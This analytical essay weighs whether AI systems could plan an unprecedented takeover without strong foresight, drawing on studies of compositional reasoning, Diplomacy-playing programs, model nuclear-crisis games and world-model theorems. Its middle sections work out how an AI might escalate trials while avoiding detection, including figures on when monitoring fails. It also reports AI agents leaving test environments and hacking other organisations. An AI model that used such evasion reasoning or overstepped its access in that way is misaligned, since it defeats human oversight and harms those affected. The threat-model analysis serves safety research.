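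Practice at combining steps also makes a difference. Xu and colleagues trained a model on linked pairs of problems, where it had to work out the first answer and use it in the second. The model averaged 30.3% across a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 28.1% after ordinary training. In two controls, it averaged 24.8% when the same pairs were put side by side without a link, and 28.0% when they were linked but the model was given the first answer. The model seems to have benefited from carrying its own results forward.

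So small models often recombine what they know, especially after practice at combining or when the parts fit together in an obvious way. They did far worse when a problem needed a new kind of idea, and training could lower their scores further. In one *OMEGA* test, a model solved 70% of the unusual matrix problems before training on the standard method, and its score fell 30 points afterward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw no new methods emerge from reinforcement learning, though their models got better at choosing and using the methods they already had.

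Sun, Cao and colleagues found one exception. They made up a family of puzzles in a programming language that no model had seen, and their model failed them even with 128 attempts at each. They first rewarded it for partly working solutions, then only for complete ones. It solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 more training steps, then its success rate rose sharply and ended at 100%. The same training failed on a harder family. So training can teach a model a method it couldn't find before, but this took hundreds of similar puzzles and a grader that gave credit for partial success. Nobody would have these for a plan that allows only one attempt.

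### How far this carries to frontier models

All the trained models in these studies had 30 billion parameters or fewer, and two of the studies date from 2025. I expect the successes to carry over to frontier models better than the failures.

Xu and colleagues found that a model with 14 billion parameters solved 70% of the three-problem chains without any practice on pairs, while the smallest model solved 40%. The ability to combine known steps therefore seems to grow with general ability, although their largest model, which uses only part of its network at a time, solved 58%. In the puzzle study, GPT-5 had some success on families where the weaker models scored close to zero.

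Scores of zero on problems that need new ideas are a poor guide to what current frontier models can do. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of the superhuman tasks that language models can now solve. The solution may have taken a new kind of idea, which would mean frontier models can produce such ideas, or it may have combined known ideas, which would mean that doing so gets a model much further than the small puzzles suggest. Either possibility is a problem for the skeptic. Still, a mathematician or a model can check a proof and discard a thousand failed attempts without consequence, which isn't true of most plans that involve other people.

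### How reliable the steps have to be

An agent that knows all the right steps can still fail to carry them out. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and each attempt at a step works 95% of the time, independently of the others. With one attempt per step, the whole plan works about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If the agent notices every failure and retries that step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, or 0.25% of the time (0.05²), and the plan works about 95% of the time (0.9975²⁰).

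This is a large improvement for one retry, but it depends on generous assumptions. If the agent notices only half of its failures, the figure drops to about 59%. If it notices every failure but can't retry five of the steps, the figure is about 75%, and most of the remaining risk comes from those five steps. In a takeover, these would include any step whose failure would alert people to it.

A test by Zhang and colleagues shows that this simple arithmetic can be too optimistic. They picked 87 tasks that their trained 27-billion-parameter model solved 97.5% of the time and put them in random groups of four. The model had to solve each task to unlock the next, with two attempts at each. Multiplying the single-task rates gives an expected completion rate of about 90% of the groups, even if the second attempts never help. The model completed only 55%. Its true single-task rate was probably a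 little below 97.5%, because the researchers chose tasks it had done well on, but this can hardly explain such a large gap.

The more likely cause is the growing log. The model worked through all four tasks in one long session, so its log still contained the earlier tasks when it started the later ones. After extra training in handing the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%. Suggesting the handoff without the training lowered the rate to 47%. Steps that are reliable on their own can interfere with one another, and an agent may need to learn how to keep them apart.

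### Does choosing the steps need simulation?

The skeptic can accept all of this and still point to the 10³⁴ sequences. Knowing the steps is no use unless the agent also knows which to take and in what order. To choose, it has to simulate where each sequence would lead.

Many of the experiments can't settle this, because the problem specifies the order of the steps. Xu and colleagues link their problems in a fixed sequence, and He and colleagues tell the model which items to insert and delete. The groups of four tasks unlock one at a time. These are good tests of whether a model can carry out a long plan, but they hardly test whether it can devise one.

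Krishnamurthy and colleagues let a model choose between working forwards and working backwards. After seeing examples of both methods, it picked between them at random, so it used the less suitable one about half the time. Reinforcement learning then taught it to work forwards on one type of problem and backwards on the other. The training rewarded correct answers and did not require the model to forecast how each method would turn out. Each type of problem came to trigger the method that had worked, which looks like a habit of choosing. However, the model chose between only two methods, on problems much like the ones in training.

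Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, extend the idea by separating skills from what they call routing, which is how a model selects intermediate results and passes them between steps. In their account, a model can learn routing patterns and reuse them just as it reuses skills. In experiments with text operations, reinforcement learning on combined examples enabled models to solve new combinations. But when the researchers left a skill or routing pattern out of this training, practising it in isolation didn't make up for the omission. The model needed examples that used it in combination. Similarly, their theory guarantees success on a new combination only if each local connection has appeared somewhere in training.

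So the skeptic is wrong that choosing and ordering steps always takes simulation. An agent can learn to do both by habit if its training has covered the connections between the steps. The skeptic has a better case when the training hasn't covered them. The *OMEGA* model mostly failed when it had to discover how two skills fitted together, and on the eight harder benchmarks, Claude had to work out how to divide the tasks before the smaller model could learn to do it. We would need to know whether a takeover involves connections that training hasn't covered, and the history of how people have seized power is some evidence.

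Even then, the simulation required may be fairly modest. The planner in the blocked corridor only had to trace links it had already recorded. An agent that knows what each step requires and what it results in can order its steps in much the same way, and a language model can do this in writing. The agent needs counterfactual simulation in the demanding sense only if a familiar step would have a different result as part of the new plan. This could easily happen if people who had ignored each step on its own began to see what the steps were leading to.

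## The reply that human writing supplies the foresight

People have written at length about how others react as a plan unfolds, including for plans that nobody has carried out. In 1965, the strategist Herman Kahn described a crisis between nuclear powers as a ladder of 44 rungs, ending in all-out nuclear war. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, points out that Kahn and others advanced the understanding of strategy without data from actual nuclear crises. Kahn had to imagine how each side would respond to the other, but his readers can use the results without repeating that work.

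A language model trained on human writing might also act on foresight it did not produce. Strategy texts, military doctrine, histories, business case studies and novels contain much advice of the form "if the opponent does this, do that", which a model could retrieve and adapt. Even if a takeover requires simulation, as the skeptic's third line claims, people may have already done much of it. The reply also fits Byrnes's view that language models owe nearly all their ability to imitation, since some of the people they imitate were good at looking ahead.

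A strategy book is in effect a lookup table that is small enough to write because it has one row for each *kind* of situation. The reader has to work out which row applies.

### From a book to a move

The board game Diplomacy is a harmless example. Seven players, each running a European power, compete for territory. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves all at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Experienced players have named many of the standard plans. In the Lepanto, for instance, Italy ships an army across the Mediterranean to attack Turkey, with Austria's help. A language model playing Italy could get from the written plan to a move in four steps:

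1. It recognises the type of situation. Turkey has sent an army to Armenia, on the Russian border, so it is busy elsewhere.
2. It retrieves a plan that suits such situations, the Lepanto.
3. It fits the plan to the case, deciding which fleet will carry the army and asking Austria for help next year.
4. It checks the plan. Will Austria keep its promise? Will Turkey bring its army home in time?

The first two steps need little or no prediction, and the third needs about as much as tracing a route on a map. Most of the prediction happens in the fourth, because a book can describe how Austria usually behaves but not whether the player running Austria in this game has just promised Russia the opposite. A model could skip the check and play the Lepanto anyway, which would often work if the book is good. Diplomacy programs provide some of the best evidence on how much the model would lose by skipping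 it.

### What Cicero borrowed and what it predicted

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy with people. Cicero learned from 125,261 online games, including nearly 13 million messages between players. In one test game, it played Austria and recommended that Italy play a Lepanto, an opening that attacks Turkey, on the grounds that Turkey had committed itself against Russia.

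Cicero combined imitation with planning. To predict what another player i would do, it assumed that the player was maximising

U = u(π) − λ · D(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, and u(π) is its expected value against the other players' policies. The policy τ is what a model trained to imitate people would predict from the board and the conversation so far, and D measures how far π departs from τ. With a large λ, Cicero predicted that other players would act as people usually do, and with a small λ, that they would do whatever had the highest expected value for them. It then chose its own best response using a very small λ, so it relied on human data more to predict others than to choose its own moves.

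This planning covered only the current turn. When Cicero wrote messages about later turns, it took the intended moves from a model that imitated humans, so the long-range part of its plans came mostly from imitation. Over 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) shows how much planning contributed in a version of the game without messages. Cicero's later results don't isolate this contribution. The researchers trained a network to imitate human players, then built a second program, SearchBot, on top of it. SearchBot took the network's most probable moves, simulated the next two or three rounds of movement, and used the results to choose its move.

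| Test | Imitation alone | Imitation with search |
|---|---|---|
| Program's score against six copies of an older imitator | 20.2% | 51.1% |
| Program's score against six copies of the other program | 0.9% | 52.7% |
| Expert human's score against six copies of the program | 22.5% | 5.7% |

SearchBot did far better than the imitator even when it considered only two candidate moves. The suggestions it borrowed evidently included good moves, but it needed prediction to pick them out.

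The researchers also trained a network to copy SearchBot's moves without searching. An opponent trained to beat this copy scored at least 42% against it, compared with at least 54% against the imitator of humans. So the copy picked up some of SearchBot's foresight by imitation alone, as the reply requires, but it was still easy to exploit.

*Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) tested the reverse, adding text to a program that could already simulate. The program played the strategy game Civilization II by simulating many possible continuations. Access to the official manual brought a 34% improvement over the same kind of search without it. Text and simulation seem to work well together, at least in games.

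Planners can also find strategies that people hadn't written down. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Diplodocus, another Meta program, played Germany with an all-or-nothing naval attack on Scandinavia. Zijlstra, one of Cicero's developers, called the attack extremely unintuitive.

### General-purpose models as strategists

Meta built these programs specifically to play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary language models on the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models generally did better. Smaller ones too often ordered their units to stay put, which the researchers thought might reflect a lack of Diplomacy strategy in the training data.

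They responded by adding written advice to the prompt, such as a warning that nearly every such order wastes a turn. Over three rounds of increasingly forceful advice, one small model's share of these orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Another model won nine games out of ten with the final prompt, up from three. Ten games is a small sample, and the final prompt also contained examples of useful orders. Still, the advice included very little about what any particular opponent would do. It mostly changed the models' default behavior, which seems to have been enough to win many more games.

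Payne tested three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's action before choosing. The actions ranged from complete surrender, at −95 on Payne's scale, to full-scale nuclear war, at 1,000. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, without the numbers.

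Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. These are decent forecasts on such a long scale, but some of the worst errors came at decisive moments. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of those it played against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it became much more aggressive as the deadline approached, and it won 75% of them. In one, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had not followed through on its earlier nuclear signals, which suggested that something was holding it back. Claude added that desperation might override this restraint but forecast only a nuclear demonstration, whereas GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

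The models reasoned about credibility, reputation and escalation much as strategists do. Payne thinks they probably learned this from human language, especially the strategic literature. But the games can't show how much of their play came from that writing. Every model had to make a forecast on every turn, so there were no games without forecasting to compare against. Payne also gave the two powers a recognisable Cold War setting so that models could draw on what they had read, and regards reasoning in a wholly unfamiliar setting as a different question.

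### Telling recall from calculation

Some studies do separate the two, but in much simpler games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) changed the payoffs of well-known experiments so that the remembered answer was no longer the best one. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split 100 points and a responder accepts or refuses. Normally a refusal leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for refusing, so it should have refused any offer below 40 and accepted any offer above 40.

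Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight models that can each run on a single consumer graphics card. Only one moved its threshold to the right place, and it was the only model trained to reason at length. Two moved theirs part of the way, two moved theirs in the wrong direction, and three never settled on a threshold.

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a nine-billion-parameter language model on games with and without familiar names. The model answered textbook games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma perfectly. The researchers then gave it unnamed grids of random payoffs and asked for strategies that an opponent could hardly exploit. It succeeded on 34% of grids with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Showing it three solved examples lowered its success rate on the two-option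 grids from 34% to 10%.

Memory may not explain all of this drop, because many textbook games are easy to solve, while random grids can require exact probabilities. The strict answer format also caused problems. But training on correct solutions to the smaller grids raised the success rate on five-option grids to 61%, counting the best of four attempts, so the model could learn to calculate and not only recall.

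Both studies used small models. Training a model to reason seems to help a lot. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people on 144 games. As the games became more complex, people and ordinary models chose the theoretically correct action less often. A reasoning model was nearly perfect, and its accuracy fell far less. Current frontier models also reason before they answer, so they probably depend less on memorized answers than most of Bin Tareaf's models did.

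The evidence from longer games is harder to interpret. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) found that models playing repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas did at least as well as the best strategies in the literature and behaved much like them, but adapted to changes less well than people. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros argue in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) that memory can't explain such play, because models that had presumably read the same literature had very different styles. Those differences are good evidence that the models weren't all following one memorized strategy. But models could learn different habits from the same literature, as people do, so the differences don't show that the models were predicting anything.

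No study discussed here distinguishes strategy borrowed from human writing from a frontier model's own predictions in a complex setting such as a diplomatic crisis. An experiment could change a rule in a crisis game so that the standard advice fails, then compare models that forecast with models that don't.

### What the books leave out

A common objection is that experts know more than they write down. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and military theorist, thought this mattered more in war than in almost any other occupation. He wrote that an architect can look up a formula, but a commander has to absorb his knowledge so completely that he can decide at any moment.

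Language models partly avoid this problem. Training stores what they learn in the network itself, so they don't have to look everything up. They can also learn from records of what people did, not just from what people said about it. Cicero's training games, for example, included many moves that the players could not have explained. But this helps only where such records exist, and there are none of an AI takeover.

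The writers also assumed human bodies, speeds and resources. An AI system can work all night and run many copies of itself, but it can't shake hands or hold public office. A book's estimate of how long a step takes, or who will notice it, could therefore be badly wrong in either direction. But the people such a system would face would still be human, and human writing is a good guide to them, probably a better one than it is to the system itself. Bakhtin and colleagues report that a program that learned Diplomacy only by playing against itself did poorly with people because it didn't follow their norms.

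Another problem is that the written record comes from survivors. Payne notes that in about eighty years of nuclear weapons, nobody has used them in a crisis between great powers. We can't tell from this whether the taboo against using them is strong or we have been lucky. Histories cover failures, and studies of coups count the unsuccessful ones, but when nobody has tried a plan, the people writing about it have had no results to correct them. Payne suggests that the models may have treated battlefield nuclear weapons as usable partly because Cold War strategists wrote about them that way. If so, the models learned the strategists' judgement along with their foresight, without any evidence that the judgement was sound.

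Opponents can read the same books, too. The two experts who played against the Diplomacy programs did much better against the pure imitator than against SearchBot, which suggests that imitation is easier to exploit. But they had many games to find its weaknesses, and the defenders against a takeover might have only one chance. Some plans also work against people who know them well. A Turkey player who has read about the Lepanto still can't get an army back from Armenia in time to stop it. How well opponents could prepare therefore depends on the plan.

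### Clausewitz on the limits of rules

The skeptic's strongest objection is that someone has to decide which advice applies, and that this decision is itself a forecast. Clausewitz made much the same point in *On War* in the 1820s. He argued that a method suits the average case, and that a principle is useful only if the commander can also recognise the cases it doesn't fit.

His example is the Prussian defeat of 1806. Frederick the Great had won battles with the "oblique order". Prussian generals used the same formation around Jena and, in Clausewitz's account, ruined their army as thoroughly as any army had ever been ruined. They had a tested plan from an excellent source, but circumstances had changed since Frederick's day.

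Clausewitz thought rules were indispensable where people lack the time or information to work everything out, especially in the lower ranks, where many small actions resemble each other and mistakes average out. In the higher ranks, a war depends on a few great decisions, each of which needs separate judgement, and he considered ready-made plans for whole campaigns worthless.

Choosing the right rule doesn't always require prediction. The small model that learned when to work forwards or backwards on arithmetic problems seems to have chosen by habit, but it had many graded attempts to learn from. When a plan has no precedent, nobody has graded the choice between two pieces of advice that both seem to fit. Claude had to make such a choice against GPT-5.2. It had written down one reason to expect restraint and another to expect desperation, and it gave too much weight to the first.

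Foresight taken from human writing therefore weakens the skeptic's third line of argument without refuting it. A system could take most of a plan from human writing and still need to make its own predictions for a few decisive choices. It might not have to predict very far ahead, since SearchBot gained a great deal by looking a few moves ahead. But SearchBot could simulate Diplomacy using the game's exact rules, and no such rules exist for how human institutions would respond to a takeover.

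## The reply that small trials can replace foresight

An AI system that can't predict how institutions would respond to a plan could take a small action and see how they respond. The agent with stored values learned to get around the blocked corridor this way, and a system might work toward a takeover similarly, keeping what worked and trying a slightly larger version each time, without ever foreseeing the whole path.

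An agent that relied on small trials would have to assume that each version will turn out much like the last. This is a weaker requirement than foresight, and smaller increases make it weaker still. An agent that doubles the scale of its attempts each time gets from 1 to about 1,000 in ten steps, while one that increases it by 10% each time needs 73. Each of the 73 steps is less likely to bring a surprise, but there are about seven times as many chances for somebody to notice what the agent is doing.

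The agent doesn't even have to choose what to keep and what to drop, because reinforcement learning does this for any system in training. Even if, as Roger points out, nobody rewards the first 1% of a takeover, training could reinforce obtaining access, because an agent that obtains a little more access than its task requires may finish more tasks. This habit could grow without takeover ever being the goal, at least until the developers noticed and stopped rewarding it.

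### What a useful trial requires

A small trial can replace foresight only if it resembles the final case, gives its result soon enough to be useful, and leaves the agent able to try again if it fails. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2026) describes two space probes that show how hard these conditions can be to meet.

NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can put a probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they can't remove gravity for eleven months, so their tests did not reproduce the conditions suspected of causing the explosion.

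The Viking 1 lander's engineers had prepared for mistakes by letting it receive new software by radio. In 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, they sent an update to protect its battery, which accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Viking could have survived many other bad updates, but after this one it could no longer receive a correction.

Feedback can also come too late. A commenter on the essay imagines a shield close to Earth meant to stop an asteroid. However fast people build it, they can't see how well it works until the asteroid arrives.

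Trials that meet these conditions can replace a good deal of foresight. Another commenter, a former aerospace engineer, recalls that until about 2009 roughly half of all CubeSats (small satellites made from standard parts) never made contact after launch or lost it within days. The failure rate has since fallen to about 20%, partly because newcomers can buy components that have already flown.

An AI agent working on software is in an even better position than the CubeSat builders, because it often gets a result in seconds and can try again. It would learn about institutions much more slowly. A company or a government may take months to react, and may react by shutting the agent down. A language model's network also doesn't change while it works, so anything the agent learns from a trial has to be saved in its log or notes, or used to train a later model.

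### The first critical try

The main objection to this reply comes from an argument that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares made about human efforts to align AI (to make it reliably do what people intend). Developers can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Whatever they learn has to carry over to AI that is strong enough to do so, and if it doesn't, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The person could repay the ten dollars and steal the billion without having changed at all, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing.

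People call this the problem of the "first critical try". According to one comment on the essay, a try is critical if failure would be unacceptable, and it is "first" to the degree that earlier tries differed from it in ways that matter. If ten identical capsules have carried astronauts to a space station and back, the eleventh flight is still critical but is hardly a first try.

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but thinks they won't learn enough. Several commenters replied that this is a question of degree, which stories about space probes can't settle. Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that people sometimes succeed at things they have to get right the first time, such as the moon landing, because they have practised enough where less was at stake.

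A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would face the same problem. I think it clearly would. At some point in a takeover, people lose the ability to reverse it, and the AI can't rehearse that step at full scale. A successful rehearsal would be the takeover itself, and a failed one would probably reveal what the AI was doing. The AI can practise only on people who are still in control and mostly unaware of the trial. They will behave naturally, but the decisive step depends on what they do once they are alarmed.

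So anyone who expects alignment to fail for this reason also has a reason to doubt that small trials could prepare an AI for takeover. An optimist who expects safety experiments on weak models to carry over to strong ones can't easily dismiss the possibility that an AI's small trials would carry over too. But the two cases differ somewhat because institutions change slowly. An AI would be testing the same opponents it had to face later, while developers test one generation of AI and then have to trust the next.

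### Why one try may not be fatal

Having a single try doesn't make success unlikely. Both sides in a war have only one try, as a commenter pointed out, and one side often wins. Yudkowsky cites the French defences of 1940 as a plan that failed on its first critical try. Germany's attack through the Ardennes forest was also a first critical try, and it succeeded.

The weaker side has a better chance in a single contest than in a longer match. If it has a 30% chance of winning any one contest, it has a 16% chance of winning a best-of-five match. But if it gets five tries and needs to win only once, its chance rises to 83%. An AI that could fail and try again would be in this last position, and its opponents would have to win every time.

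Much therefore depends on what happens after a failure. One commenter was very skeptical that a failed takeover attempt would lead to lasting prevention of later ones, and another guessed that an AI would get between 10 and 1,000 tries. Neither gave much evidence. The 83% figure favors the AI because it is based on the assumption that a failure makes the next try no harder.

Another commenter compared a superintelligent AI to an adult who has to win a single game of chess against a baby and has no reason to worry. The comparison may hold for a system far enough ahead of us, but it doesn't support the reply about small trials, because the adult wins by seeing further ahead on the board, which is the ability the trials were supposed to replace. The first system to attempt a takeover might also be much less far ahead of us than the adult is of the baby.

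An agent could avoid a critical try altogether only if no single step were decisive, as in a gradual loss of human control.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose people notice each trial with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all go unnoticed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each trial has a 2% chance of being noticed, the chance that 50 trials all go unnoticed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance is about even after 34 trials and below 2% after 200. The agent that doubles its scale ten times goes unnoticed 82% of the time. The more cautious agent that takes 73 small steps is better protected from surprises, but it goes unnoticed only 23% of the time because more people are exposed to its trials.

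This is probably too favorable to the agent that doubles, because larger trials should be easier to notice. Suppose its first trial has a 0.1% chance of being noticed and the chance doubles with each trial, reaching 51% at the tenth. It then gets through the first eight unnoticed 77% of the time, but through all ten only 28% of the time. Most of the danger comes from the last two trials, which also most resemble the final case, so the agent can't easily get the information it needs without a high risk of being noticed.

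However, people who notice a trial may not do anything about it. If they respond by ending the series with probability r each time they notice, the chance that the series continues to the end is (1 − pr)ⁿ. The results for 50 trials vary a great deal:

| Assumption | Chance that nobody stops the series |
|---|---|
| People notice 2% of trials and always respond | 36% |
| People notice 2% and respond half the time | 61% |
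| People notice 2% and respond one time in ten | 90% |
| People notice 2% and never respond | 100% |
| Trials look like ordinary work, so people notice 0.1% and always respond | 95% |
| Monitoring either misses every trial or catches 4%, with equal probability, and people always respond | 56% |

These percentages are only illustrations, but they show that the skeptic needs people to recognise a trial for what it is and act on it, as well as notice it. This is harder when an agent's ordinary job already involves opening files, sending messages and spending money. If agents carry out a million harmless tasks and 0.1% of them look suspicious, reviewers have 1,000 false alarms to check. Fifty real trials, each with a 2% chance of being noticed, would add one real alarm on average, and the reviewers might well dismiss it with the rest.

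In the last row, people notice 2% of trials on average, as in the first row, but missing one trial makes them more likely to miss others. That seems realistic, since whatever hid the first trial will often hide the second. But noticing one trial can also lead people to notice others, since someone who catches the thirtieth may go back through the logs and find the other twenty-nine.

### Trials inside a simulator

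An agent could also run its trials in a simulated environment, where failure does little harm and outsiders see nothing. Whether this counts as trial or simulation depends on when the agent does it.

An agent might try an action in software before taking it and watch the result. This is counterfactual simulation, even if the world model is a separate program like the rover's digital twin. If the simulated trials happen only during training, the agent may later act from habit.

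The first case supports the skeptic's claim that a takeover needs simulation, but it weakens the claim that present systems can't simulate, because an agent that predicts badly might still run a program that predicts well. In the second case, a habit could be enough, but then training would have included a precedent, even if only a simulated one. Few developers would have a reason to build a training environment that rewards seizing power, though they have plenty of reasons to build environments that reward the separate skills.

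Practice on a copy of a program should carry over well because the copy behaves like the original, but nobody has such a copy of a government. Even a good simulation is useful only to someone who knows when to believe it. Yudkowsky mentions that the French command ignored some French war games before 1940 suggesting that Germany could come through the Ardennes.

### Do failed attempts close the path?

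In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). This reply depends on escalation, in which an agent builds on one success by trying something larger, and leaving a test environment does not yet qualify. But people did notice these events, so the events are some evidence about how people respond.

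The European Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December. Stanciuc reports that it could open formal investigations that month or in January and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. However, the law exempts research, and Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents.

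This response is real but slow. OpenAI made its disclosure in July, and five months later the Commission had not opened a formal case. The companies could improve their own test environments much faster. Carlsmith considers AI agents that each seek power without coordinating. People have more time to regain control if the attempts come six months apart than if they come a few days apart. A regulator that needs half a year to act might keep up with attempts every six months, but not with attempts every few days.

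A warning prevents further attempts only if people draw the right lesson from it. One of Yudkowsky's commenters thinks an attempt that killed dozens of people would alarm everyone, but one that killed nobody probably wouldn't. The same commenter fears a series of clumsy failures that companies treat as security problems and patch one by one. The public might conclude that AI systems can't do much harm, while later systems learn from the earlier ones' mistakes. Later systems could plausibly learn this way, because developers train new models on text that includes reports of such failures. But defenders can read the same reports, and they also have the logs.

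A capable system might also avoid small attempts because they would warn people. EleutherAI, an AI research group, mentions the worry that scheming models would deny people the experience they could otherwise learn from. A system that held back would be harder to catch early, but it would also miss what the trials could have taught it and would need some other way of knowing how people would respond to the decisive step.

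## The view that AI systems can already simulate new situations

Someone could accept the third line of the skeptic's argument, that an unprecedented plan needs simulation, but reject the fourth, that present systems are bad at it. The replies about known steps, borrowed foresight and small trials are instead meant to show that a system could manage a takeover with little foresight of its own. If present systems can already simulate new situations well, the lack of precedent is hardly any comfort, because a system could work out in advance what nobody has seen.

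An agent may learn a world model without being trained to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design or training. Their result challenges one of LeCun's reasons for denying that language-model agents can predict the results of their actions, which is that developers train them to produce text and actions, not to model the world.

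### Reading a world model from an agent's bets

The theorem defines "good enough" with a regret bound, which compares the agent with the best possible agent in the same environment. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

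If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The required success rate is therefore lower for goals that even the best possible agent couldn't reliably achieve.

Suppose a robot's environment contains a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. We don't know this figure and can't look inside the robot, but we can give it goals and watch what it does. The proof uses a procedure like this one:

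1. We give the robot a goal it can achieve in two ways. It must press a red or a blue button, then push the door 100 times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pressed blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.
2. We watch which button it presses. The robot can't make the door any less sticky, so all it can do is bet on the likelier result.
3. We repeat this for every k from 0 to 100. A competent robot presses blue when k is small and red when k is large.
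4. We note where it switches. The best possible robot switches at k = 30, the first value for which "at most k" is the better bet. Dividing by 100 gives 0.30, the door's true probability.

If we do the same for every action in every state, the robot's choices alone give us a full world model in LeCun's narrow sense.

We can learn nearly as much from a much worse robot. With δ = 0.5, it may be only half as likely to succeed as the best possible robot, but it still has to switch between 28 and 32. Below 28, and from 32 upward, one bet is more than twice as likely to win as the other, so pressing the wrong button would break the bound.

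For a transition with true probability P, the theorem guarantees an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The goal with 100 pushes has a depth of 201, so for the door and δ = 0.5, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.065. This bound shrinks as the agent gets better or can handle longer goals.

The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent must see the whole state and never choose at random. Hardly any real institution meets these conditions. But Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents that broke the regret bound. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, there were some goals at every depth that their agents failed completely. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and its error fell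 as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random. An agent that tosses a coin between red and blue reveals nothing, but it wins only half its bets, so it can't meet the regret bound Cifuentes requires, which has δ below 0.5. A random agent that meets the bound still has to favour the better bet whenever the gap between the bets is large enough. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original statement of the theorem suggests.

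### What a general agent need not know

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain enough information to build a world model, but as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A complete enough lookup table, which makes no predictions, would also satisfy the regret bound, and we could recover a world model from it.

An agent doesn't need a world model to be good at goals it must achieve with its next action. A second theorem in the same paper shows that if an agent is optimal only at such goals, we can learn nothing about the environment's probabilities from its choices. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, and that knowledge can be a habit.

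The bound is also weak for rare events. If an event happens once in a thousand times, the agent can handle goals of depth 201, and δ is 0.1, the error is guaranteed only to be at most about 0.0033. That is more than three times the event's probability, so an agent could meet the bound while treating the event as impossible. This matters for a takeover because the system may have rarely or never encountered the reactions that would stop one, such as a government shutting down data centres.

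The guarantee also holds only for the environment in which the agent meets the bound. An agent that is very good at software goals must know how software behaves but may know nothing about how a parliament behaves. Even in a familiar setting, adapting to a changed environment takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one, as Richens and colleagues point out. For example, if a bell always rings when a warning light comes on, an agent can plan well without knowing whether the bell triggers the light. If somebody disconnects the bell, the agent needs to know this to predict whether the light will still come on.

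The theorem supports the skeptic's third line better than it refutes the fourth. By the theorem, an agent that can achieve many long goals must have a world model. But we could conclude from this that present systems have a good model of human institutions only if we already knew that they were good at achieving goals there, which the skeptic doubts. The theorem's support for the third line is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover an agent that can carry out only one long plan.

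### Whether agents use what they can predict

Experiments give better evidence of whether agents use forecasts. Qian and colleagues gave AI models access to a perfect simulator. Llama 4 Maverick used it the most, in over 99% of cases, and had the largest drop in average success rate, from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to simulate before each action made the results even worse.

Some agents kept planning and replanning without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured instead of comparing several. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of cases, and its success rate on a grid puzzle rose from 77% to 89%. Qian and colleagues did not test any Claude or Gemini models. They suggested that training could teach agents to use simulation better.

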